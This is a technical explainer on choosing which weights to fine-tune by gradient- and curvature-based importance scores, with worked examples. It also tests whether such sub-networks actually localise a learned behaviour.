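# Choosing which weights to fine-tune by second-order importance scores, and whether this localises what a model learns

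## Fine-tuning part of a network, and what it would mean to localise a behaviour

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained neural network, usually to improve it at one task or change how it behaves. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all of the network's weights, the numbers adjusted in training. Selective fine-tuning lets only some of them change and keeps the rest fixed. One family of methods chooses these weights by giving every weight an importance score, which estimates how much the network's error would change if that weight were set to zero. Training then changes only the sub-network formed by the highest-scoring weights.

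Fine-tuning only such a sub-network might take fewer resources and disrupt the model less. The sub-network might also be where a newly learned behaviour is located, in which case someone could inspect, protect or remove the behaviour there. These claims are separate, because a method can make fine-tuning more efficient without showing where the behaviour is located.

### How a model learns

A neural network passes its input through layers of connected nodes. Each connection has a strength, called a weight or parameter, and a large language model has billions of weights. The model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is a single number that measures how poor the model's predictions are. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, averaged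 over many tokens. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69.

The gradient has one entry per weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. A training step moves each weight a little way against its entry:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient entry

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into stages. In pretraining, developers run this procedure on an enormous, varied dataset for weeks or months to produce a base model, which they then fine-tune. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on a smaller, chosen dataset, typically prompts paired with the responses they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and training rewards the desirable ones and penalises the others. The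 reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check of, for example, a maths answer or a piece of code. Both methods update the weights by gradient steps, so developers can restrict which weights change in either one. The weight delta is the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the original ones.

Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, and the most common way round the expense is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. The method freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two small matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

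W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is small and α is a constant that scales the addition. A 4,096 by 4,096 W has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 8 have 65,536 in total. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. LoRA by itself does not select among the entries of W, since the product BA can change all of them, though the change has rank at most r. Some selective methods score the individual entries of B and A instead of the original weights.

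### Update masks and loss masks

An update mask is a list of ones and zeros, one per weight, that marks which weights training may change. Multiplying the gradient by the mask, entry by entry, cancels the step wherever the mask has a zero. Here is one step on a network of four weights, with a learning rate of 0.1:

| Weight | Before | Gradient entry | Update mask | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.46 |
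| 2 | −1.20 | −0.10 | 0 | −1.20 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 1 | 1.98 |

Weight 3 has the steepest gradient but does not change, because the mask alone determines which weights are updated. *Raise a Child in Large Language Model* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2021) defines its method with this masked step and distinguishes it from pruning, which deletes weights. The frozen weights are still used every time the model runs, so all four weights contribute to the output before and after the step, and what weights 1 and 4 learn depends on the other two.

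A loss mask is also a list of ones and zeros, but it has one entry per token, marking whether that token counts towards the loss. Conventional instruction tuning, as *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) describes it, sets the loss on the prompt's tokens to zero, so the model learns to produce the response and not the prompt. A loss mask therefore changes the gradient for every weight, while an update mask discards the gradient for some weights. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) use both in *LoRA-PAR*, computing importance scores from the loss on the output tokens only and then freezing the weights that score low.

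### Why select weights at all

Training fewer weights saves storage. Hu and colleagues estimate that a full copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, takes up about 350 gigabytes. A hundred fine-tuned copies would therefore take up about 35 terabytes, while a hundred small LoRA updates add only a few gigabytes to a single copy. Training also needs less memory, because the usual optimisers store extra running values for each weight they train but not for frozen ones. A mask over the original weights saves less than one might expect. For example, the method of Xu and colleagues still computes the gradient for the whole network and then discards part of it.

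Fine-tuning only part of a network may also reduce forgetting, which is damage to what the model could already do. Xu and colleagues expect that holding the other weights at their pretrained values will preserve much of the model's general ability. This is plausible but not guaranteed, because a small change to a few weights that many computations share could still do widespread damage.

A more ambitious hope is to locate a behaviour in particular weights. Huang and colleagues compare a model to the brain and propose that different "subregions" of its weights might specialise in quick answers and in multi-step reasoning. They also mention a proposal to find the layers most critical to safety and freeze them during later fine-tuning to preserve safe behaviour. A separate literature covers removing behaviours. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026), a paper on pruning and editing a small language model,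 notes that knowledge editing assumes that a specific behaviour occupies a small part of the weights.

One of Xu and colleagues' methods draws a new random mask at every training step to choose which weights to update. The rationale is that the noise keeps the model from overfitting a small dataset, which doesn't depend on where the chosen weights are. So if masked training beats full fine-tuning, the gain could come from updating fewer weights at each step, regardless of which ones.

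### Four tests of localisation

To say that a learned behaviour sits in a sub-network S could mean at least four things.

*Containment* means that fine-tuning changed no weight outside S. Anyone with the weights from before and after fine-tuning can check this by comparing them, without running the model.

*Sufficiency* means that S alone produces the behaviour. The usual check on a fine-tuned model is grafting, which copies the fine-tuned values of the weights in S into the original model, leaves the other weights unchanged, and tests whether the behaviour appears. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to one component of the network at a time. What counts as "alone" varies. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) sets every weight outside the sub-network to zero, except for the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back and some small scaling parameters.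 This is much harsher than grafting, where the rest of the pretrained model still works and may supply most of the skill.

*Necessity* means that the behaviour fails without S. An experimenter can test this by either returning the weights in S to their values before fine-tuning or setting them to zero. Zeroing also removes whatever those weights did before fine-tuning, so a failure after zeroing is weaker evidence about what the network learned during fine-tuning.

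*Specificity* means that other behaviours do not depend on S. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) define this unusually precisely in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*. They look for the components that a model uses to answer an open question about the capital of France. Disabling those components should not affect the model's ability to answer open questions about other countries' capitals, or to judge whether the statement that Paris is the capital of France is true. Asiaee's *Specialist Mediators* (2026) measures the average size of the change on other domains, counting improvements as well as losses, since either shows that the components do more than one job. Any such test is limited by its list of other behaviours, because a sub-network can look specific if nobody tested the behaviours that disabling it would damage.

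A set of weights S can easily be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, or the reverse. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever some internal sum exceeds 1, and fine-tuning has raised the contributions of two weights, *a* and *b*, from 0 to 1.5 each. Let S be the weight *a*. Grafting *a* into the original model brings the sum to 1.5 and the model refuses, so S is sufficient. Returning *a* to its old value in the fine-tuned model leaves the 1.5 from *b*, and the model still refuses, so S is not necessary. If the threshold were 2 instead, *a* could not produce a refusal alone, but removing its contribution from the fine-tuned model would prevent one, so S would be necessary but not sufficient. Chang and Bergen describe both situations in real networks, where one circuit may duplicate another's function or perform only one step of a longer computation.

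They also observe that the whole model is trivially necessary and sufficient for everything it does. To support a claim of localisation, S must therefore be small, or at least pass the specificity test. The whole model fails that test badly.

Few real sub-networks pass or fail the ideal test outright, so they have to be judged by another standard. Removing almost any sizeable piece of a network harms it a little, so *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes a test of "partial necessity", in which removing the candidate sub-network must do more harm than removing a randomly chosen piece.

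It also matters whether a behaviour is being located in the weights or in the activations. Weights are fixed once training ends, while activations, the values that the nodes take on as the model runs, change with each input. Sun and colleagues warn that a component can look decisive in the activations merely because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier layers, when the capability is stored in the weights of those earlier layers. Copying activations from one model into another therefore gives evidence about which components a behaviour passes through, but only indirect evidence about which weights hold it.

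### Control

The practical aim of localising a behaviour is to switch it off, or keep it on, without harming the rest of what the model does. *Scalpel and Brush* adopts the standard from the knowledge-editing literature that an edit succeeds only if it changes the target behaviour and leaves everything else intact, so every evaluation needs control queries on unrelated matters. *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar standard for reversing a fine-tuned behaviour. The behaviour must stop, and the model's whole distribution of outputs must also move back towards that of the original. A model that stops refusing because it now produces gibberish would meet only the first requirement.

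Necessity and specificity together come close to control, but they only describe what happens when an experimenter disables S, and a developer may want to modify the behaviour rather than abolish it. Asiaee stresses that finding a causal site and implementing an update there are distinct claims. Control also does not require locating the behaviour in the weights. *Scalpel and Brush* also describes work that switches properties such as tone or refusal on and off by adding a fixed vector to a model's activations, without changing any weights. Controlling a behaviour therefore does not prove that anyone has found the weights responsible for it.

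### Why containment alone says little

Selective fine-tuning achieves containment almost automatically. If the mask freezes 95 per cent of the weights, every change lies in the other 5 per cent. Putting those weights back to their old values makes the learned behaviour vanish, but this doesn't prove that the behaviour is localised in them, because doing so restores the original model whichever weights the mask left trainable.

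Subtracting the weight delta does remove the behaviour, but this would happen after any fine-tuning, because the subtraction restores the original weights. Hu and colleagues list this as an advantage of LoRA, since subtracting BA recovers W, which can then be used for another task. The same arithmetic applies to full fine-tuning, where the delta covers every weight, and to fine-tuning a randomly chosen sub-network. Grafting is no better as proof, since copying all the changed weights into the original model rebuilds the fine-tuned one. Once containment holds, these versions of necessity and sufficiency therefore follow automatically, however the experimenter chose the weights.

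Lin and colleagues make a stronger claim for containment. Their method compresses the weight delta into a sparse set of channels and returns everything outside that set to its original state, so they describe the set as necessary "by construction". The inference is sound. When fine-tuning is unrestricted, a sub-network that researchers pick out afterwards may have a duplicate elsewhere, like the weight *b* above, that keeps the behaviour going. Containment rules out a duplicate that fine-tuning itself created, but it cannot rule out that the same data would have trained the behaviour just as well into a different set of weights. In that case, the location reflects the experimenter's choice and not any organisation in the model.

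The behaviour can also depend on weights outside S, even if only S was trained. Suppose developers fine-tune 1 per cent of a model's weights until it answers every question in French. The model's ability to write French was acquired in pretraining and is mostly in the frozen weights, and the changes to the other 1 per cent may do little more than trigger it.

Containment also doesn't separate one learned behaviour from another. If the same fine-tuning run taught the model some medical facts and a politer manner, subtracting the delta removes both. Someone who still has the original model could get the same result by running that instead. It is harder and more useful to remove one behaviour while keeping everything else that fine-tuning taught the model.

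### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have approached the question from several directions, and each kind of evidence bears on different tests.

| Evidence | Tests it can address |
|---|---|
| Training the top-scoring weights, and as many random ones for comparison | None of the four directly. The comparison shows whether the score picks weights that train well. |
| Measuring how far the selected weights overlap between tasks | Specificity, indirectly. Heavy overlap counts against it, but slight overlap does not establish it, because a score is only an estimate. |
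| Grafting or reverting weights after unrestricted training | Sufficiency and necessity, and specificity where researchers also measure other tasks. |
| Editing or erasing knowledge at located weights | Necessity, specificity and control. Brief retraining on other data can then show whether the knowledge had gone or was only suppressed. |
| Fixing the location before training starts | Containment by design. The other three need experiments that run the chosen part alone or disable it. |

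## How the importance scores are derived, and what they measure

Zeroing the weights one at a time and running the model on the data each time would measure every weight's importance directly, but with seven billion weights, that would take seven billion runs. Practical methods use derivatives to estimate the effect of zeroing each weight, because a single pass through the data yields a gradient entry for every weight.

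### Expanding the loss

Let w be the current value of one weight, L(w) the loss at that value and δ a change to the weight. A second-order Taylor expansion replaces the loss near w with a parabola that has the same height, slope and curvature there:

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + gδ + ½hδ²

The slope g is the weight's entry in the gradient, and the curvature h is the rate at which g changes as the weight moves. For a whole network, the second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian, with one row and one column per weight. Each weight's own curvature lies on the diagonal. The off-diagonal entries describe how moving one weight changes the slope for another.

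Zeroing the weight means choosing δ = −w, which gives

change in loss ≈ −gw + ½hw²

The importance score is the size of this change:

score = |gw − ½hw²|

Huang and colleagues rank weights by this formula, with an approximation in place of h. The score leaves out the sign of the change in loss, so a weight whose removal would lower the loss can rank as high as one whose removal would raise it. The formula also relies on the parabola staying accurate from w to zero, a greater distance for a large weight.

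### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

The formula comes from pruning. Around 1990, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, wanted to shrink a trained network by deleting the weights whose loss would do the least harm. Their network read handwritten digits from zip codes and had 2,578 adjustable weights, so even its Hessian had about 6.5 million entries. They made three simplifying assumptions:

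- The "diagonal" approximation ignores the off-diagonal entries, so the cost of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate costs.
- The "extremal" approximation assumes that training has converged to a minimum, where every slope g is zero.
- The "quadratic" approximation ignores everything beyond the second-order terms.

When g is zero, the score reduces to ½hw², which "Optimal Brain Damage" calls the saliency. It can't be negative, because the loss never curves downwards at a minimum. The paper computes all the diagonal curvatures with a backward pass that takes about as much compute as calculating the gradient.

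They then checked the estimate in a small network trained to a minimum of the loss, deleting weights in order of saliency and comparing the actual loss with the predicted one. The two agreed well for roughly the first 800 deletions, or 30 per cent of the weights. After that they diverged, partly because the neglected off-diagonal terms add up and partly because the quadratic approximation is less accurate when larger weights are deleted. Deleting the smallest weights first raised the loss considerably more than deleting by saliency, and deleting at random raised it too much to show on the same plot.

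Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, dropped the diagonal assumption. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, finds the cheapest way to bring one weight to zero when all the others may shift to make up for it. If c is that weight's diagonal entry in the inverse of the Hessian, the resulting rise in the loss is

saliency = w²/(2c)

When the Hessian is diagonal, c is 1/h and the formula reduces to ½hw². Otherwise the two formulas can give very different scores. Suppose two weights both equal 1 at a minimum, each have a curvature of 1, and are linked by an off-diagonal entry of 0.9. Zeroing the first while holding the second fixed raises the loss by 0.5, but if the second can adjust to 1.9, the loss rises by only 0.095. Zeroing both raises it by 1.9, although their diagonal scores add up to 1.0. The diagonal formula therefore overstates the loss from removing either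 weight when the other can adjust, and understates the loss from removing both.

Hassibi and Stork found strongly non-diagonal Hessians in every problem they examined. In one, they trained a nine-weight network on XOR, where the correct output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Deleting the smallest weight, or the one that Optimal Brain Damage selected, left a network that could not solve the task even after retraining. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight, adjusted the rest and kept the error at zero. When the network was trained from other starting points, the simpler methods sometimes selected the correct weight too, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time.

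Redundancy of this kind matters for localisation because a list of the highest-scoring weights could leave out an entire mechanism. In the earlier example, where either of two weights can trigger a refusal alone, both have a removal importance of zero, but zeroing both stops the refusal.

The full Hessian is too large to compute for current models. For a model with seven billion weights, it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nearly all the scores for fine-tuning go back to using only the diagonal.

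### Why the gradient term returns

Le Cun and colleagues could drop gw because they scored the network on the task it had just learned. Fine-tuning starts from weights that suit the pretraining loss but uses a different loss. If the new data consist of maths problems that the model mostly gets wrong, many of the slopes are far from zero, and ignoring gw could discard most of the estimate. The curvature h can also be negative, since the weights are not at a minimum of the new loss.

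Whether the gradient term belongs in the score depends on which loss is expanded. Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Importance is Not Static*, want to protect abilities the model already has, so they expand the loss on the old tasks, assume its gradient is close to zero and keep only the curvature term. Huang and colleagues expand the loss on the task the model has yet to learn, so they keep both terms.

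### The Fisher diagonal in place of the Hessian

The usual substitute for h is the Fisher diagonal, which needs only first derivatives. Its entry for a weight is

F = average of (∂ log p(y | x)/∂w)²

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to output y for input x. The average runs over the inputs in the data and, for each input, over outputs drawn from the model's own predictions.

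Apart from its relation to the Hessian, F measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to a change in a weight, though that sensitivity need not be useful for the task. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Where to Adapt Matters* that changing one weight by a small amount δ shifts the model's output distribution by about ½Fδ², measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

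Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, explain when F also approximates the curvature of the loss. They split the Hessian into two parts. The first, the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, comes from how the loss curves as the network's outputs change. For the ordinary loss of a language model, it equals the Fisher matrix. The second comes from how the outputs themselves curve as the weights change, multiplied by the errors in the outputs, so it shrinks as the errors shrink and is zero if the model fits the data perfectly.

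The Fisher diagonal is therefore best justified when the model already fits the data. In fine-tuning, the errors that make gw worth keeping also weaken the case for replacing h with F. F does have the advantage of never being negative.

### The empirical Fisher and its critics

Computing F exactly requires a separate gradient for every possible output, which is manageable for ten image classes but not for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Most implementations therefore use the empirical Fisher, which squares only the gradient for the answer in the dataset.

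Kunstner and colleagues object that the empirical Fisher, despite its name, is not a sample-based estimate of F, because it uses the dataset's answers instead of answers sampled from the model's predictions. For example, suppose a weight w directly controls the choice between two tokens, so that the first has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The curvature of the loss and the exact Fisher are both p(1 − p). If the first token is always the right answer, the empirical Fisher is (1 − p)².

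| Probability p of the right token | True curvature and exact Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

On an unfamiliar task, where the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.10, the empirical Fisher is nine times too large. Once the model has learned the answer, it is about a hundred times too small. The empirical and true Fisher would agree if the first token were right in exactly a fraction p of cases, where p is the probability the model gives it. The usual defence of the empirical Fisher is that the model's probabilities do match the data at a good optimum. Kunstner and colleagues reply that practical models are unlikely to meet the conditions for this. The defence also doesn't apply to a model far from the optimum.

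*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already described the empirical Fisher as considerably less useful as a curvature matrix. Methods that use it can still work despite both criticisms. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that some do because squared gradients reflect how noisy the gradients are, rather than the curvature of the loss. Both papers are mainly about optimisers, which use the matrix to set the size and direction of each step. A selection method only needs the right ranking, so it can tolerate an error that scales all the scores by the same factor. But the error in the table depends on p, so the scores of weights that matter for different examples can be off by different factors.

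van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, measured the practical effect. He tested elastic weight consolidation, which reduces forgetting by penalising changes to weights with a high F on earlier tasks. An image classifier learned five tasks in succession, each with two classes from the CIFAR-10 dataset, and he averaged its final accuracy over 30 runs.

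| How F was computed | Accuracy (%) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly, on all the data | 84.91 | 972 |
| Exactly, on 500 examples | 84.57 | 668 |
| One output per example, drawn from the model | 83.77 | 817 |
| Empirical Fisher | 83.28 | 817 |
| Empirical Fisher, squared after combining each batch | 83.38 | 667 |
| No penalty | 69.53 | 627 |

The exact versions did best, but each version's standard error was about 0.7 points, so the order of neighbouring rows is uncertain. Even the crudest version gained nearly 14 points over no penalty. Drawing the output from the model took no longer than using the dataset's answer, and it gives an unbiased estimate of F. The computation needed for the exact version is therefore a poor reason to choose the empirical Fisher.

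### Squaring before or after averaging

The batched version in the last comparison is another shortcut. Standard software returns one combined gradient for a batch of examples, so many programs square that instead of squaring each example's gradient and then averaging. If two examples have gradients of +1 and −1, the average of the squares is 1, but the square of the average is 0. On a simpler benchmark of handwritten digits, van de Ven found that the batched version matched the exact one's accuracy, but only with a penalty setting orders of magnitude larger.

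Shrinking every entry of F by the same factor can change a ranking by the score |gw − ½Fw²|, because it shrinks the second term but not the first. It doesn't change a ranking by F alone, and elastic weight consolidation has an adjustable constant that can compensate for it.

Wang, Qi and Xu (2025), in *LoSiA*, adopt the shortcut deliberately. Their method repeatedly selects a sub-network by importance and trains it, and they want scores that cost almost nothing during training. They replace F with the square of the batch's average gradient, which turns the score into

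|gw − ½(gw)²|

The importance score depends only on gw, the product of a weight and its gradient. When gw is small, its square is negligible and the ranking is practically the same as ranking by |gw|. The formula looks second-order but contains no separate information about curvature. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the approximation error, but the bound is of the order of the squared gradients, as is the term they are approximating. The approximation discards the variance of the gradients across examples.

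Keeping that variance may not change the scores much in a large model. With the empirical Fisher F, the ratio of the second term to the first is ½ × (F/g²) × |gw|. If gw is one millionth, the terms are equal only when F is two million times g². F/g² can be that large where the examples' gradients almost cancel, but elsewhere the full score is also close to |gw|.

The appendix to *LoSiA* contains two sign errors that cancel, so the final score has the correct sign, but they could mislead anyone implementing the formula. The derivation correctly expands the loss to reach gw − ½hw², then states that F equals −h. That would hold if h were the second derivative of the log-probability, but h is the second derivative of the loss, which is the negative log-probability, so F should approximate +h. The same line also equates F with minus the average squared gradient, which should have no minus sign.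 A reader who accepted F = −h and inserted an ordinary, positive F would get |gw + ½Fw²|, in which the terms add where they should partly cancel.

### Removing a weight and training it

The formula estimates what happens when someone deletes a weight. A fine-tuning method has to decide whether to train it, and the same parabola gives a different answer to that question. If h is positive, the best change is δ = −g/h, and it lowers the loss by

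update gain = g²/(2h)

The weight's current value does not appear. Here are three weights for which the two measures disagree:

| Weight | w | g | h | Change in loss if removed | Removal score | Best value | Update gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | +0.06 | 0.06 | 1.75 | 0.00125 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.015 | 0.015 | −2.95 | 0.45 |
| C | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0125 |

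A's removal score is four times B's, but training B could lower the loss 360 times as much. The network depends on A, which is already near its best value. B hardly contributes at present, and its small score reflects a decrease in loss when it is removed, since zero is slightly closer to its best value than 0.05 is. The figure of 0.45 assumes that the parabola holds over a change of 3, which is doubtful for such a small weight. But the order does not depend on that assumption, because one small step of gradient descent lowers the loss by about the learning rate times g², which is 900 times as much for B as for A.

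For C, the two terms of the removal score cancel. Its best value is 0.5, halfway between its current value and zero, so the parabola has the same height at both points. A method that ranks by removal score would put C last and freeze it, although training it could gain ten times as much as training A.

Completing the square shows how the measures are related. If w* is the weight's best value, then

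change in loss if removed = ½h(w*)² − update gain

The first term is large for any weight that should be far from zero, including one that already has the right value. Selecting weights by removal score can therefore use the training budget on weights that need no training.

When the score reduces to |gw|, it shows which weights would change the loss most if every weight changed by the same percentage. A large weight with a moderate slope can then have a large effect on the loss. This partly justifies the score, but ordinary gradient descent does not change weights by equal percentages, so the justification does not describe how the selected weights will train.

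The mismatch is extreme in LoRA. B starts as all zeros, so every entry of B has a removal score of zero. The gradient for A passes through B, so it is also zero, and so is the score of every entry of A. Yet the entries of B have useful gradients, which is how LoRA normally begins to learn. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by filling both matrices with small random numbers before scoring. This produces usable scores, but each score depends partly on the random number its entry received.

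In *LoSiA*, Wang and colleagues argue that a sub-network will imitate full fine-tuning most closely if it includes the weights with the largest gradients, but they select weights by the removal-based score. In an appendix, they compare the two criteria on LLaMA-2 7B by masking the unselected weights in layers 10 to 25 and testing the model on science questions. When they masked a large share of the weights, the model performed better if the remaining weights had been selected by the removal-based score. This is expected, because masking tests the effect of removing weights, and it does not show which weights are best to train.

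The distinction also limits what a score can contribute to localisation. Before fine-tuning, a high removal score means that the pretrained model already relies on the weight when it processes the new data. That is relevant to whether the weight is necessary for the model's current abilities. A removal score cannot locate a behaviour the model has not yet learned, because that behaviour is not yet in the weights.

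### Other scores

Xu and colleagues rank weights by the empirical Fisher alone, computed once before training, and train the top-ranked weights. They assume that the weights most important to a task have the highest Fisher values. But the average of squared gradients equals the square of the average gradient plus the variance, so a weight can rank highly because different examples give it large gradients of opposite sign. Its average gradient may then be near zero, and training it may achieve little. Lin, Xue and colleagues use nearly the same quantity for the opposite purpose. They keep a running average of squared gradients during training and freeze the weights where it is highest, to protect what the model has learned.

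Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MaZO*, derive a score for the decision that a fine-tuning method actually faces. Their method trains without backpropagation, by estimating gradients from the loss at randomly perturbed weights, and the estimates get noisier as the number of trainable weights grows. They therefore want to freeze the weights that would contribute least. They adapt the reasoning of Optimal Brain Surgeon, but hold a weight at its current value instead of moving it to zero. If u is the distance the weight would move in the best joint update of all the weights, and c is its diagonal entry in the inverse Hessian as before, then freezing it forgoes an improvement of

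u²/(2c)

With a diagonal Hessian, u is the size of g/h and c is 1/h, so this equals the update gain g²/(2h). The full version also accounts for how much training the other weights can make up for leaving one fixed. Take two weights with curvatures of 1, an off-diagonal entry of 0.9 and slopes of 0.3. Training either one alone can lower the loss by 0.045, and training both can lower it by only 0.047. The full formula therefore gives each weight a score of about 0.002, because training the other alone achieves nearly the same reduction as training both. The diagonal formula scores each at 0.045 and might select both.

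Zhang and colleagues compute a much cruder score than the one they derive. They replace the gradient with the inputs to a layer, x, and the Hessian with the products of those inputs, xxᵀ. For a single input, this preserves the relative sizes of the gradients within one row of a weight matrix, because the row's gradient is x times a single number. That number varies between inputs, so the substitution is only approximate over a dataset. The substitution also means that the scores no longer depend on the right answers. They also add two terms, one for the effect of freezing the weight during a single training step and one for the weight's size.

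Two recent methods favour small weights, which a removal score tends to rank low. One of them, *GEM* by Kang, Kim and colleagues, selects weights by the ratio |g|/|w|, on the grounds that a step of a given size matters more to a small weight. The paper's derivation relates the fall in the loss to the relative size of the whole update, but it does not show that choosing individual weights by this ratio reduces the loss most. For a fixed learning rate, the first-order fall in the loss from training one weight depends on g² and not on w. *GEM* also reports an experiment on a small language model, OPT-125M, in which the ratio produced the largest relative changes and the largest estimated fall in the loss of four selection rules. The rule nearly guarantees the first result, because it selects the weights whose gradients are largest relative to their size.

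Choudhary, Sulaiman and colleagues (2025), in *GaLLoP*, use almost the same formula, |g|/(|w| + ε), where ε is about 10⁻⁸ and prevents division by zero. Their reason is different. A large gradient suggests that the weight is relevant to the new task. Changing a small weight should do less damage, because small weights are supposedly less important to what the model already knows. They acknowledge that small weights are not always the safest to change. Another weakness is that a weight very close to zero can rank first even if its gradient is tiny. For example, a weight of 10⁻⁶ with a gradient of 10⁻⁵ has a ratio of about 10, higher than B's ratio of 6.

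Applied to the same three weights, with F equal to h, the formulas give these rankings:

| Score | Formula | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal Brain Damage | ½hw² | 0.08 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | A, C, B |
| Removal score with gradient | size of gw − ½hw² | 0.06 | 0.015 | 0 | A, B, C |
| *LoSiA*'s batch version | size of gw − ½(gw)² | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.049 | C, A, B |
| Fisher diagonal alone | F | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.1 | B and C, then A |
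| Update gain | g²/(2h) | 0.00125 | 0.45 | 0.0125 | B, C, A |
| Gradient-to-weight ratio | size of g/w | 0.005 | 6 | 0.05 | B, C, A |

These examples were chosen to make the scores disagree, and the scores may agree more often on real weights. Still, two methods can both be described as training the "most important" weights and select quite different ones. How much this affects accuracy has to be tested separately by experiment.

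### Why some layers dominate the ranking

Scores are also hard to compare across layers. The gradient for a connection is the activation entering it multiplied by an error signal coming back from the output. Each later layer can enlarge or shrink that signal, so all the gradients in one layer may be several times larger than those in another. Squaring turns a tenfold difference in gradients into a hundredfold difference in the Fisher diagonal. A single cut-off for the whole network could therefore select weights mostly from a few layers.

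In real models, gradient sizes differ greatly between layers. Wang and colleagues summed the absolute gradients in LLaMA-2 7B's attention value matrices and got about 84,000 in layer 5 and 13,000 in layer 25. These matrices are the same size, so the average absolute gradient differed by a factor of 6.5, or about 42 when squared. Pang and colleagues found that the average empirical Fisher in several Llama models was generally high in the early layers, fell in the deeper ones and rose again near the end.

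Such a difference may mean that some layers are more sensitive, but part of it can come from arbitrary scaling of the weights. Suppose two matrices act one after the other with nothing nonlinear between them, as LoRA's A and B do. Multiplying every entry of the first by 10 and dividing every entry of the second by 10 does not change the model's behaviour. However, the Fisher diagonal and the gradient-to-weight ratio both fall by a factor of 100 in the first matrix and rise by a factor of 100 in the second. The quantities gw, hw² and g²/h stay the same, so this rescaling does not affect the removal score or the update gain.

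Several methods try to keep the selected weights from all falling in a few layers. Lin, Xue and colleagues rescale the scores in each layer to run from 0 to 1 before applying a common cut-off. This does not guarantee each layer a fair share, because one exceptionally high score can push all the others in its layer towards zero. Kang and colleagues set a separate number of weights for each layer, which is larger when the layer's gradient-to-weight ratios are high and spread over many weights. Wang and colleagues select a sub-network separately in each layer, and Zhang and colleagues compare weights only within a row. Fixing the number of weights per layer or per row solves the problem, but the researchers are then choosing how the selected weights are spread across the network, so that spread cannot count as evidence of where a task resides.

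## From scores to a trained sub-network: one procedure step by step

LoRA-PAR, a method by Huang and colleagues, covers every step from importance scores to a trained model. It tries to give separate parts of a LoRA adapter to System 1, fast and intuitive thinking, and System 2, slow and deliberate thinking, a distinction borrowed from psychology. The procedure sorts training questions into these two kinds, scores every element of the adapter matrices B and A on each kind, and selects the elements with high scores. Supervised training then updates the elements selected for quick questions, and reinforcement learning updates those selected for multi-step ones.

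Their main model is LLaMA-2 7B. They attach rank-8 adapters to six matrices in each of its 32 layers, three in the attention part and three in the feed-forward part. This gives about 17.9 million trainable elements, or 0.27 per cent of the number of weights in the model itself. The model's own weights all stay frozen.

### Sorting the questions

Several other language models see each question with its answer and vote on whether it is System 1 or System 2, after being told to judge as LLaMA-2 7B would. A question counts as System 1 if it needs only recall or a simple inference, and as System 2 if it needs several linked steps.

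Huang and colleagues tested the sorting on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy after training was 27.60 per cent with a split by five voters and 25.85 per cent with a random split. The gap is 23 of the 1,319 test problems, which is about the size of the sampling error. A split by a single model without the role-play instruction did slightly worse than the random one. These results are weak evidence that the vote finds two kinds of thinking. GSM8K's problems all take at least two steps by design, so on this dataset the vote can only separate easier problems from harder ones.

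### What the loss mask does

For scoring, Huang and colleagues take 100 questions of each kind. They join each question to its answer and give every prompt token the label −100. A label is normally the token that the model should predict, but the training software excludes any position labelled −100 from the loss. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to format everything before the assistant's turn, count its tokens, and set that many labels to −100. The prediction at the last prompt token still counts toward the loss, because its target is the first token of the answer.

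*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that people commonly mask the prompt because loss on its tokens wastes gradient signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. Huang and colleagues also mask it so that a high score means an element helps to produce the right answer, not that it helps to model the question. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) points out that fine-tuning without the mask also produces a language model of the training text.

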